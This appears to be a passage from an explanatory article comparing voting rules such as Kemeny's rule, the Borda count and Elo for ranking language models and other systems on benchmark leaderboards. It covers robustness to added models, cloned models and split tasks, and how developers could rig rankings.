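We can work out the Kemeny winner on XTREME from the published Borda points. With 15 systems and four task groups, the maximum is 56 points. The leader, ULR, has 55, so it was first on three groups and second on the other. It therefore beats every other system on at least three of the four groups, and Kemeny's rule must also rank it first. The GLUE points are harder to interpret. The leader has 1,430, but nine tasks and 105 systems allow at most 936. The calculation must have used at least 14 columns, perhaps because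 some GLUE tasks report more than one metric, which would have given those tasks extra votes.

The differences were much larger when Colombo and colleagues ranked systems that generate text, using nine datasets of summaries, image captions, dialogue and translations. They treated automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, along with human ratings, as the voters. For each metric, they ranked the systems on every text and combined those rankings with a Borda count, then used a second Borda count to combine the results across metrics. The correlation between this order and the order by mean score ranged from 0.01 to 0.52.

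They also tried a single Borda count over all texts and metrics at once. On eight of the nine datasets, the three methods each ranked a different system first. Oddly, the one-stage and two-stage Borda counts barely agreed, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.28, even though both add up the same text-level ranks. Either the systems are almost indistinguishable on these datasets or the calculation went wrong. In both cases, the low correlations with the mean are weak evidence that the choice of rule matters.

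### Tampered tasks

Real leaderboards have no known true order, so Colombo and colleagues also simulated one that does, with 20 systems and 20 tasks of 20 test items each. The scores of system *n* vary randomly around φ × *n*, so higher-numbered systems are better, and φ controls how clear the differences are. They then tampered with some tasks by drawing the scores of system *n* around −*n*, which reverses the true order.

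They measured the error as the normalised Kendall distance between each method's order and the true one. This is the number of tampered tasks, out of 20, that pushed the error above 0.75, at three values of φ:

| Method | Tampered tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Mean score | 2, 3 and 5 |
| One Borda count over all test items | 5, 7 and 10 |
| Borda count per task, then over tasks | 10, 11 and 11 |

The ordinal methods clearly did better, but the design partly explains the size of their advantage. Neighbouring systems differ by 1 point on average on a tampered task and by only φ on an honest one. With φ = 0.1, two tampered tasks add 2 × 1 = 2 points in the wrong direction, while the 18 honest tasks add 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 in the right one. The mean therefore fails with two tampered tasks because their scores are ten times as spread out. If the tampered tasks had the same spread as the honest ones, the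 mean would rank the systems correctly until about half the tasks were reversed, like the two-stage Borda count.

Kemeny's rule should behave much like the two-stage Borda count in this simulation. In the pairwise counts, a task that reverses the true order exactly cancels one that preserves it, so the true order has the smallest total disagreement as long as most tasks preserve it. The simulation therefore supports ranking models within each task over averaging their scores when scales differ, but it gives no reason to choose between Kemeny's rule and two-stage Borda.

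Another test multiplied one task's scores by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking any ordinal method produces. Colombo and colleagues report that doubling one task's scores gave the mean an error above 90%. This is hard to reconcile with the set-up they describe. If all the tasks share the same true order, doubling one task's scores gives its noise more weight but shouldn't nearly reverse the ranking.

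### Stable is not the same as correct

Colombo and colleagues tested the rankings on real data by dropping tasks. They ranked the systems on a random subset of a benchmark's tasks and measured the correlation with the ranking from all tasks, repeating this 100 times for each subset size. The Borda count had consistently higher correlations than the mean on all the benchmarks they report, with the clearest advantage when 25% to 75% of the tasks remained. They conclude that the Borda ranking is more robust.

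However, they compared each method with its own result on the full data, which measures how much the result depends on the particular tasks, not whether it is right. A rule that always listed the systems alphabetically would have a perfect correlation at every subset size. The mean probably does worse partly because tasks with widely spread scores have the most influence on it, so its ranking changes a lot when one of those tasks drops out. This is a drawback if the spread is an accident of the metric, but not if those are the tasks on which the systems truly differ.

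A fairer test would use data that no method had seen. Lanctot and colleagues ran such a test in their 2023 study of voting rules, using the Diplomacy games on which they later tested SCO. Copeland's method, which counts how many opponents each player beats, made significantly fewer errors than Elo on the held-out games, and the Borda count made significantly more. (In the later test, Copeland's method and Elo tied.) So the Borda count can do worse than Elo when the comparisons are very unevenly spread and the theoretical link between the two rules no longer holds.

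### Eight voting rules without Kemeny's

Rofin and colleagues applied eight voting rules to GLUE, SuperGLUE and VALUE, a benchmark of video understanding. They left out Kemeny's rule because finding its winner is NP-hard and because others often approximate it with the Borda count. But an exact solver could have handled all three leaderboards, which had 30, 22 and 7 systems.

On GLUE, the mean and most of the voting rules put the same system first. Two procedures picked a different winner, including the Threshold rule, which favours systems that come last on the fewest tasks. On SuperGLUE, the mean, the Borda count and Minimax (which prefers the system whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest) put the same system first, although Minimax tied it with the human baseline. Copeland's method and two rules that give a lot of credit for first places put the human baseline first. VALUE had no clear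 pattern of disagreement, which Rofin and colleagues attribute partly to how close together the systems were.

Their correlations over the whole leaderboard are much lower than those of Colombo and colleagues. They report 0.41 between the Borda count and the mean on GLUE, where Colombo and colleagues report 0.92. The sets of systems differ, but their 0.41 is also hard to reconcile with their other figures. The two methods share the same top seven and bottom seven systems and order the top seven almost identically, so a correlation of 0.41 would require them to put the 16 systems in the middle in almost exactly opposite orders. A calculation error seems more likely, so the agreement among the top systems is probably the more reliable result.

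The human baseline is the most informative entry, because people do very well on some GLUE tasks and worse on others. Lanctot and colleagues added a human player to a comparison of game-playing agents on 54 Atari games, with a similar effect:

| Rule | Human on GLUE, out of 30 | Human on Atari, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 15th | Not reported |
| Plurality (number of first places) | 2nd | 1st |
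| Borda count | Below 7th | 6th |
| Elo | Not run | 6th |
| Copeland | Tied for 4th | 7th |
| Kemeny | Not run | 7th |

On Atari, the human player has the best score on 19 games, more than any agent, but loses to six of the nine others on most games. Plurality counts only first places, so it ranks the human first, while pairwise rules also count the losses. On GLUE, the human baseline ranks higher under Copeland's method than under the mean. Kemeny's rule would probably move it up too, since Copeland's order is usually close to Kemeny's, but nobody has published the result.

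Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned seven models on GLUE and ranked them on accuracy, efficiency and social bias together. DeBERTa led on accuracy, but the Borda count put the smaller, more efficient DistilRoBERTa and DistilBERT ahead of it, mainly because each task came with four efficiency measures, such as running time and estimated carbon emissions, so most of the votes were about efficiency. When they gave accuracy a weight of 0.4 and efficiency and bias 0.3 each, the top three became DistilBERT, ALBERT and BERT. Kemeny's rule would also need weights like these to keep the efficiency measures from dominating the ranking.

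### Where Kemeny's rule was run

Lanctot and colleagues compared Kemeny's rule with eight other voting rules and Elo in their 2023 study. On Atari with the eight original agents, every method ranked the agent Rainbow first, and the rankings differed only in where they placed A3C. Kemeny's rule put A3C fourth, ahead of Dueling DDQN, while the Borda count and Elo put Dueling DDQN ahead of A3C. This disagreement means little, since the two agents tie by pairwise majority.

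Elo ranked the agents in exactly the same order as Borda on these data, both with the original eight agents and after the human player and a random player were added. We should expect this when every agent plays every game.

A clearer disagreement came from a small experiment with prompts. Lanctot and colleagues wrote seven instructions for a language model that summarises descriptions of tourist destinations, and tested them on five tasks. Each task scored a summary by how many questions a reader could answer from it, minus a small penalty for length. The prompts were the "models" here:

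| Rule | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Use simple words | Keep nearly all the details |
| Borda count | Keep nearly all the details | Use simple words |
| Plurality | Keep only the most important information | Use simple words |

The "simple words" prompt beats each of the others on at least three of the five tasks, so it is the Condorcet winner and Kemeny's rule ranks it first. The Borda count picks the "details" prompt, by 22 points to 21. The two methods therefore pick different winners on real language-model data. With only five tasks and close scores, one changed result could reverse either outcome, so the experiment doesn't show which prompt is better.

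The study has no Kemeny results for its larger language-model benchmarks, but we can derive part of one. On AgentBench, whose 25 models date from 2023, the first six places in the Kemeny ranking are certain, as explained earlier. Here are those six models with ChatGLM2, the model whose place changes most:

| Model | AgentBench's own weighted average | Borda count | Elo | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
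| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Instant | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| text-davinci-002 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| ChatGLM2 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 7 or lower |

The average, which divides each task's scores by the task's mean before combining them, gives the same top six as Kemeny's rule. The Borda count and Elo don't, because they put ChatGLM2 fifth even though Claude Instant and text-davinci-002 each win more tasks against it than they lose. So on this benchmark the average approximates the top of the Kemeny ranking better than the Borda count, which people often use for this purpose.

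The largest difference in the study comes from missing scores. In April 2023, Lanctot and colleagues combined 39 test scenarios from HELM, some of which lacked scores for some models. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 beat every other model by pairwise majority on the scenarios they shared, so any rule that respects a Condorcet winner puts it first. It wasn't in the top ten by Borda count, probably because it had scores on fewer scenarios and earned no points on the others. Neither result is satisfactory, because the Borda count treated missing scores as bad scores, while the pairwise rules gave first place to a model that others had faced on only part of the benchmark. Kemeny's rule on observed pairs would have the same weakness as the other pairwise rules, so a leaderboard with large gaps should show how many tasks each comparison is based on.

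### What leaderboards use now

The plain average is still the most common choice in 2026, and HELM now uses it instead of the mean win rate. MMTEB uses a Borda count, fev-bench uses a geometric mean of relative errors, and LMArena uses Bradley-Terry ratings.

No major public leaderboard appears to publish an exact Kemeny ranking. Readers can compute one if a leaderboard publishes its full table of task scores, and an integer-programming solver should usually be enough for a few hundred models. Some papers do use the rule, including the study of data extraction from medical reports mentioned earlier, but usually with something other than benchmark tasks as the voters.

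### Models that rank each other

*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Kemeny's rule to combine the judgements of language models. For each question, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic (versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5) each wrote an answer, then ranked all six anonymous answers, including their own. Kemeny's rule combined the six rankings into one order, which is easy to compute because six models have only 720 possible orders. The method then averaged each model's place over all the questions. This last step is a Borda count with questions as the voters, so the overall ranking isn't a Kemeny ranking.

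Gao and colleagues compared the result with the order of the same models by human votes on LMArena. They did the same for a ranking by accuracy. The table gives the Kendall correlation with the human ranking:

| Benchmark | Ranking by accuracy | Peer rankings combined with Kemeny's rule |
|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 0.138 | 0.467 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.086 | 0.867 |
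| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.298 | 0.733 |
| MMLU | 0.894 | 0.733 |

They write that their approach agrees better with human judgement on every benchmark, but accuracy agrees better on MMLU. With six models there are only 15 pairs, so 0.867 means one pair in the wrong order and 0.733 means two.

More importantly, this comparison changes two things at once. One ranking comes from correct answers and the other from models' opinions of whole answers, which is closer to what Arena voters judge. The improvement could come entirely from the opinions, with Kemeny's rule adding nothing. To isolate the rule, we need to compare it with other rules on the same peer rankings, which Gao and colleagues also did, question by question, on a general test set written by GPT-4:

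| Rule | Mean Pearson correlation with human ranking | Mean Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Borda count | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Average rank | 0.300 | 0.322 |

(Dodgson's rule ranks highest the model that needs the fewest swaps of neighbours to become a Condorcet winner.) Kemeny's rule is best by one measure and second-best by the other, but its lead is small. The correlations vary between questions with a standard deviation of about 0.5 for Pearson and 0.35 for Kendall, and the published averages imply that there were only 48 questions. This is mild evidence for using Kemeny's rule to combine judges, and little evidence about combining tasks.

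### Algorithms ranked across hundreds of games

The largest recent application uses Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO), which fits ratings to a smooth version of the Kemeny objective. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write search algorithms that can play any game from its rules, then compared the result with 15 established algorithms on more than 400 games.

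Averaging would not work because the games have different payoff scales, and Elo was a poor fit because some algorithms beat each other in a cycle within a single game. Li and colleagues instead used AlphaRank to rank the algorithms within each game. AlphaRank models a population that keeps switching to whichever algorithm does better against the current one, and ranks the algorithms by the share of time the population spends on each. SCO then combines these rankings, one ballot per game, into ratings between 0 and 1,000.

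These are the averages over five separate runs of the discovery process, with 50 milliseconds of thinking time per move:

| Set of games | Games | New algorithm's rating | Best established algorithm's rating | Smallest share of ballots won against any rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 50 | 509.3 | 506.8 | 58.7% |
| Unseen games | 19 | 509.4 | 506.6 | 52.4% |
| Computer-generated games | 360 | 509.0 | 506.9 | 56.6% |
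| Games with neural networks | 17 | 508.9 | 508.1 | 52.9% |

Because all the ratings fall between about 490 and 512, they are hard to interpret on their own, and Li and colleagues publish the pairwise shares for this reason. On average, the new algorithm ranks above each rival on more than half the games in every set, so a rule that respects pairwise majorities should also put it first. With neural networks, its 52.9% share against the standard algorithm PUCT has a standard error of 8 points, which makes the two effectively tied.

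The closest rival by rating isn't always the closest by pairwise share. On the unseen games, RPO has the highest rating of the established algorithms but loses to the new one on 56.3% of ballots. Score-Bounded is rated three points lower and loses to the new one on only 52.4%. This is expected in a ranking of all 16 algorithms, since a rating also reflects results against the other 14. Li and colleagues don't report a Borda count for the same ballots, so their study shows that the Kemeny objective is practical at this scale but not that it changed the outcome.

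## What happens when models or tasks are added, removed or copied?

The comparisons so far used fixed sets of models and tasks, but both change on a live leaderboard. Developers submit new models and new versions of old ones, maintainers retire models, and later editions of a benchmark add or drop tasks. The nine-task profile from Zhang and Hardt is small enough that we can work out what Kemeny's rule does in each case.

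### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. No ordinal benchmark can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- *Non-dictatorship*: no single task determines the final order whatever the other tasks show.
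- *Pareto efficiency*: if every task ranks X above Y, so does the leaderboard.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of X and Y depends only on how each task orders X and Y, and not on which other models are listed.
- *Universality*: the rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.

Kemeny's rule and the Borda count both violate the third condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, but satisfy the others. Pairwise majority satisfies the third condition but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

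The theorem covers only ordinal benchmarks. With plain average scores, the order of two models never depends on a third, which is an advantage of averaging. Leaderboards lose this advantage when they rescale each task by the best and worst scores on the list, as in the earlier example where one weak system reversed the order of three others.

### Adding or removing one model

The table shows how several changes to the nine-task profile affect the ranking under three rules. It includes ranked pairs, which accepts the widest majorities first, because that rule handles copies differently.

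| Change | Kemeny's rule | Borda count | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A-B-C | A and B tie, then C | A-B-C |
| Add a model D just below B on every task | A-B-D-C | B-A-D-C | A-B-D-C |
| Remove B | C-A | C-A | C-A |
| Remove C | A-B | A-B | A-B |
| Replace C with four copies, C1 to C4 | B-C1-C2-C3-C4-A | C1-B-C2-A-C3-C4 | A-B-C1-C2-C3-C4 |
| Split each C-A-B task into three | C-A-B | C-A-B | C-A-B |

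The second row is Zhang and Hardt's example. D loses to B on all nine tasks, so adding D gives B nine more wins. A gains only six, because D beats A on tasks 5 to 7. B now has 19 wins and A has 16, which breaks their tie although no result between them has changed. (Zhang and Hardt print a win rate of 17/36 for A, but their rankings give 16/36.) The Kemeny ranking, A-B-D-C, keeps A, B and C in their old order. It reverses only C's win over A, which has a margin of 1, while every other order reverses margins of at least 3.

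Removing B reverses the Kemeny order of A and C. A was ahead of C only because of their results against B. Without B, only their direct comparison remains, and C wins it by five tasks to four.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the ranking is for. If each model's ability is a single quantity, B is relevant because the results against it are good evidence that A is stronger than C. If the models have different strengths, the results against B have little bearing on A and C, and it would be hard to explain to C's developer why C moved up when someone else's model was retired.

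Kemeny's rule does satisfy a weaker version of independence. If we remove the first model or the last one, the rest keep their order. Removing A leaves B-C, and removing C leaves A-B. The first model is above all the others, so its disagreements with the task rankings are the same however we order the rest. If the rest had a better order, we could put the first model back on top and get a better order of the whole list. The same argument works for last place.

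Young called this *local independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In 1988 he used it to prove that Kemeny's rule is the only rule that treats all tasks alike, treats all models alike, returns the common ranking when every task agrees, and is both consistent and locally independent (theorem as stated in Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, 2022). This second justification doesn't assume the Condorcet property, so it may persuade someone who thought that property too close to the conclusion. The Borda count isn't locally independent. In the nine-task profile, it ties A and B, but removing C, the last-placed model, puts A ahead.

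Local independence lets us remove models from the top and bottom of a Kemeny ranking one at a time without changing the order of the rest, so any unbroken stretch of the ranking is also the Kemeny ranking of those models alone. For example, a site that shows only the top twenty models lists them in the same order as it would if it ranked only those twenty. Likewise, a new model that enters in last place does not change the order of the others.

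A new model that enters in the middle of the ranking can change the order of the others, but only through majority cycles. Kemeny's rule separately orders each group of models linked by such cycles, so, leaving ties aside, adding or removing a model can reverse two others only if all three belong to the same group. A newcomer can displace a Condorcet winner only if it beats or ties with that winner by pairwise majority. Five of the seven benchmarks examined earlier had a Condorcet winner, so the mediocre models usually submitted to those five couldn't have changed first place under Kemeny's rule.

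### Copies of a model

A *clone* is a near-copy of a model that ranks next to the original on every task. Zhang and Hardt's D is a clone of B, though they don't call it one. Under the mean win rate, B's developer could therefore have broken the tie with A by releasing a slightly worse version of B.

That clone didn't affect Kemeny's ranking, but clones can. Suppose C's developer lists C four times. Each copy beats A by one task, so an order with A first now reverses four margins of 1, for a total of 4. Ranking B first, then the copies, then A reverses only A's win over B, for a total of 3. B moves to first and A drops from first to last, although no comparison between any two of the original models has changed. If C is listed three times, the two orders tie.

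Adding copies of the leader can also make it lose first place. With six copies of A, keeping A above B and B above C means reversing C's win over A six times, for a total of 6. Ranking C first, then the copies of A, then B reverses only B's win over C, for a total of 5, so C comes first. A successful open model with many lightly modified versions could lose its place this way.

Copying the model didn't move it to first place in either case, and this is true of Kemeny aggregation in general. To put a family of clones first, an order has to reverse every majority that the family loses, and each extra copy adds that whole penalty again. If another order beats the best order with the family on top, it also adds a smaller penalty per copy, so it stays ahead. Under the Borda count, copies can move a model to first place. In the table, C1 goes from last place to first, with 34 wins against 31 for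 B, because it beats three slightly worse copies of itself on all nine tasks.

A developer with two different models can still gain an advantage under Kemeny's rule. If one company owns both B and C, and C loses to B but beats A, the company can put B first by releasing more versions of C. It is unclear whether anyone would try this, since it requires a cycle at the top of the leaderboard and a good idea of its margins.

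Ranked pairs keeps A first in this example because it compares margins instead of adding them. Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-orderings*, connect the two rules. They raise each reversed margin to a power *p* and choose the order that minimizes the sum of these powers. With *p* = 1 this is Kemeny's rule, and for large enough *p* it gives the same order as ranked pairs, provided no margins are zero or equal. As *p* approaches 0, the method counts reversed majorities and ignores their size. With four copies of C and *p* = 2, reversing C's wins over A still adds 4 to the total, but reversing A's win over B adds 9, so A stays first. B would need ten copies of C to take the lead.

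Ranked pairs resists clones, but Young and Levenglick's theorem implies that it is not consistent. That may be a good trade on a leaderboard with many model variants. Single transferable vote repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places. Boehmer and colleagues also list it as resistant to clones, but it can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

Families of model variants are common. In the BIG-Bench Hard data that Gordienko and colleagues use in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, 4,507 models come from 718 developer accounts, about six per account. Most of these aren't exact clones, since variants of one model usually rank close together but aren't adjacent on every task. The calculation above is therefore a guide to the direction of the effect, not its size.

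A simple remedy is to keep one model per family when computing the order. Another is to divide the weight of each pair that includes a copy by the number of copies. If each of the four copies of C has a quarter of the weight, reversing all their wins over A adds 1 to the total disagreement, as it did before the copying, and the original order returns. Either way, someone has to decide which models form a family.

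These remedies don't stop a developer from gaining by luck when it enters several copies of a model. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study this problem on sites such as LMArena in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model behind the ratings is correct, so copies would bring no advantage with unlimited votes. With limited votes, each copy's rating has its own random error, and the developer benefits from the luckiest copy, which they call the lottery-ticket effect. If two developers each enter an equally good model, each has a 50% chance of leading. If one of them enters a second copy and the errors are independent, its chance rises to about 67%.

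This happened in an experiment that Hays and colleagues describe. Singh and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of a model to the site, and one ranked several places above the other, although their confidence intervals overlapped. In Hays and colleagues' own simulations, calibrated to the site's data, some models could substantially improve their rank with one or a few clones.

Their fix asks each developer to rank its own models in advance. Where the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their fitted scores, so a lucky copy can't score above the one its developer ranked higher. They prove that a developer then gains little from clones, at most an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*s* for *s* votes per pair. The same problem affects task benchmarks whenever near-identical checkpoints get slightly different scores. Kemeny's rule can't correct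 for it, because the task rankings it combines already reflect that luck.

### Copies of a task

Now suppose that the models stay the same but the benchmark's maintainers split each of the two C-A-B tasks into three subtasks that rank the models in the same way. There are then 13 tasks instead of nine:

| Pair | Before | After | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6 to 3 | 10 to 3 | 7 for A |
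| B against C | 7 to 2 | 7 to 6 | 1 for B |
| C against A | 5 to 4 | 9 to 4 | 5 for C |

B's win over C is now the narrowest, so Kemeny's rule reverses it and returns C-A-B. C goes from last to first without any new information about the models. The Borda count and ranked pairs give the same new order, so resistance to cloned models doesn't protect a rule against cloned tasks. Any rule that gives each task one vote has this problem. Splitting each task into two would have been enough to produce a tie between A-B-C and C-A-B.

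How a benchmark divides its material into tasks is often a matter of convenience. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a larger benchmark could count it as one task or 57. If a task is split into three subtasks that rank the models the same way, giving each subtask a third of a vote restores the original margins. This works when the subtasks have a known parent, but it is harder to apply to tasks from different sources that test the same skill.

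*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tests another way to handle copied prompts. It rates models and prompts through the equilibrium of a game, and its method for choosing the equilibrium ignores exact copies. Adding up to 1,000 near-copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro does badly made Elo ratings more and more skewed, while the equilibrium ratings changed only gradually. The result doesn't involve Kemeny's rule, but it shows that a method can ignore redundant prompts without anyone having to label them.

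Adding a new task that isn't a copy can also make a model lose first place, even if the model wins that task outright. Suppose Y beats X by a margin of 3, X beats each of four other models, P, Q, R and S, by 5, and each of those four beats Y by 1. Among the four, each model beats those listed after it by 1. All the margins are odd, so some set of tasks produces them.

The Kemeny ranking is X-P-Q-R-S-Y, which reverses only Y's win over X, a margin of 3 tasks. Putting Y first would reverse its four losses of 1 task each, for a total of 4. Suppose a new task ranks the models X-Y-P-Q-R-S. Y's margin over X falls to 2, but its four losses become ties. Y-X-P-Q-R-S then contradicts no majority, so Y moves from last place to first, and X loses the lead despite winning the new task. This happens because the new task helps Y against four models and hurts it against only one. It can't happen with the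 Borda count, where a model that wins a new task gains at least as much as any other. The reversal depends on several narrow margins at once, so it is probably rare.

### Choosing a smaller set of tasks

Maintainers also remove tasks on purpose. BIG-bench Lite keeps 24 of BIG-bench's more than 200 tasks so that evaluation takes less compute. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025) define what it could mean for such a subset to be representative. They call anything that ranks the models a "metric", so tasks count as metrics.

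Their first definition, *positional representation*, prevents under-representation. For a group size *g* and every *r*, a model in the top *r* on *g* of the original tasks must be in the top *r* on at least one task in the subset, on at least two if it was there on 2*g* tasks, and so on. With 100 tasks and *g* = 10, a model that comes first on 23 tasks must come first on at least two tasks in the subset. The second, *positional proportionality*, also prevents over-representation. For every model and every *r*, the share of tasks that rank the model in the top *r* may change by at most ε. If a model comes first on 20% of the tasks and ε is 4%, it must come first on 16% to 24% of the subset. In the worst case, the number of tasks needed for this grows in proportion to log(*n*)/ε² for *n* models.

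A subset with positional proportionality approximately preserves the Borda count, which depends only on positions. It doesn't have to preserve the Kemeny ranking. Take the nine-task profile and add these nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A-B-C |
| 1 | B-C-A |
| 2 | A-C-B |
| 2 | C-B-A |
| 2 | B-A-C |

Each model finishes first, second and third equally often in the two halves, so either half has the same share of first, second and third places for each model as the full set of 18 tasks. Over all 18 tasks, A beats both B and C by 10 to 8, and the Kemeny ranking is A-B-C. On the nine new tasks alone, B beats both A and C by 5 to 4, and the Kemeny ranking is B-A-C. To preserve a Kemeny ranking, a smaller benchmark should instead match the share of tasks that each model wins against each other model.

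A subset that represents the full benchmark also keeps its imbalances. If 40 of 45 tasks test coding, a representative subset will mostly test coding. Procaccia and colleagues offer a more general version in which the subset has to represent groups of tasks, but the user still has to choose the groups.

### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of existing benchmarks to find out how much real rankings move. *Diversity* is how much the task rankings disagree, from 0 if they are identical to about 1 if they are random. *Sensitivity* is the largest shift in the final ranking that Zhang and Hardt could produce with changes that should not matter.

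For benchmarks that average scores, the test replaced some of a task's labels with random ones. This narrows the gaps between models without changing their order, which in effect reduces the task's weight. For benchmarks that use the mean win rate, the test ranked the top 20% of models, then searched the other 80% for the subset that would disturb this ranking most. The search doesn't always find the worst case, so the true sensitivity could be higher.

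| Type | Real benchmarks | Correlation of diversity with Kendall distance | Correlation of diversity with largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Mean win rate | 11 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

More diverse benchmarks were less stable in both groups. The Open LLM Leaderboard was among the most diverse, at 0.82, and label noise could reverse 54% of its pairs and move one model 86% of the possible distance. GLUE had a diversity of 0.16, and noise could reverse 11% of its pairs. At the extremes, one task copied 100 times gives a perfectly stable ranking with no diversity, while purely random scores give high diversity and an unstable ranking. So a maintainer can make a benchmark look more stable by adding near-copies of its tasks, but the split-task example shows that this also moves the models that do well on those tasks to the top.

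These figures are worst cases. The noise could replace nearly all of a task's labels, which is almost the same as deleting the task. When at least half of the labels had to stay intact, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% to 13%. More than half of the win-rate benchmarks had a model that could move at least 50% of the possible distance, but seven of the eleven list only 26 models. The top 20% of 26 models is about five models, so 50% of the possible distance is only two places.

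Zhang and Hardt didn't test Kemeny's rule. The label noise wouldn't affect its ranking, because the task rankings stay the same. Extra models could affect it only through cycles in the majority preferences, so its sensitivity would be zero on a benchmark whose majorities form a single order both with and without those models. The mean win rate can change even on such a benchmark. Diverse tasks are more likely to produce cycles, so Kemeny's rule probably has a similar but milder trade-off, though nobody seems to have measured it.

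In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues tested a smaller and more realistic change, adding one model. For each of MMLU's 57 subjects, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, response time and output length. They then added another model and ranked them again. In 44 subjects, at least one pair of the original 15 switched order. In high school world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's.

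That is a high rate, but the test makes flips easy. With only three voters, average ranks are often close, and a change in any of the 105 pairs counts. Pairwise majority would have avoided every flip. Kemeny's rule would have avoided flips outside the cycles, but this combination of metrics often produces cycles, so Kemeny's rule would probably have changed some of the orders too.

### Rigging a benchmark by training on it

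A developer can also change a leaderboard by training a model on the test data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues count the smallest number of tasks that a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to first place. They assume that the model then gets a perfect score on those tasks and that its other scores don't change. They repeated the calculation for every model on two benchmarks:

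| | Mean score | Median score | Pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, tasks needed by a typical model, of 24 | 13 (54%) | 12 (50%) | 12 (50%) | 22 (92%) |
| MMLU, subjects needed by a typical model, of 57 | 16 (28%) | 23 (40%) | 29 (51%) | 44.5 (78%) |
| Models that could lead BIG-Bench Hard with five tasks or fewer | 0.98% | 1.04% | 0.33% | 0.49% |

(A "typical" model here is the median over all the models.)

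The mean win rate is by far the hardest for a typical model to rig, because the leader beats nearly every other model on nearly every task. A model that beats all the others on the 22 tasks it trained on, and half of them on the other two, has a mean win rate of about 96%. Under pairwise majority, winning 12 of the 24 tasks is always enough, because the model then at least ties with every rival. The mean score is even easier to rig on MMLU, where a typical model can gain many points on a few subjects.

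The last row of the table matters more for a public leaderboard, since the developers with the most to gain usually have a model that is already near the top. By this measure, pairwise majority was the hardest to rig on BIG-Bench Hard. About 15 of the 4,507 models could take the lead with five tasks or fewer, compared with about 22 under the mean win rate and 44 under the mean. However, the confidence intervals for pairwise majority and the mean win rate overlap.

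The study didn't include Kemeny's rule, but part of the answer follows from its definition. Kemeny's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, so, ties aside, a model needs to train on no more tasks to come first under it than under pairwise majority. Ties matter because Gordienko and colleagues accept a model that ties some of its majorities, and they count a tied score on a task in its favour. If no scores tie, such a model comes first in at least one Kemeny ranking, because moving it to the top adds no disagreements, but it may share first place. Training on 13 of the 24 tasks would give a model first place outright, unless a rival already has a perfect score on some of them.

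A model can sometimes come first under Kemeny's rule by training on fewer tasks than it would need to become the Condorcet winner. In the nine-task profile, C beats A but wins only two tasks against B, so it has to train on three more tasks to become the Condorcet winner. Training on two of the tasks ranked A-B-C is enough to put it first under Kemeny's rule. C then beats A by seven to two and loses to B by only five to four, while A beats B by six to three, so the rule overrides B's narrow win over C and returns C-A-B.

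On this test, the developer of a weak model could probably rig Kemeny's rule much more easily than the mean win rate. How well Kemeny's rule resists rigging by developers of strong models is unknown. The mean win rate's advantage also depends on the list of competitors staying fixed. A developer who can add entries may not need to train on the test data, since C1 reached first place in the Borda count once three weaker copies of it were on the list.

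Gordienko and colleagues prove that choosing the best tasks to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count, but integer-programming solvers found the exact minimum for every model in their study, so the hardness offers little protection. *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation* (2026) studies similar problems for Kemeny's rule, including bribing voters and deleting candidates or whole rankings. One of these problems, which has a fast algorithm, is relevant to leaderboards with missing scores. Given incomplete rankings and a desired order, the algorithm decides whether the missing candidates could be placed so that the order's total disagreement with the rankings stays within a given limit. A reader could use it to find the lowest total disagreement that a developer's preferred order could reach if every unpublished score turned out in that order's favour.
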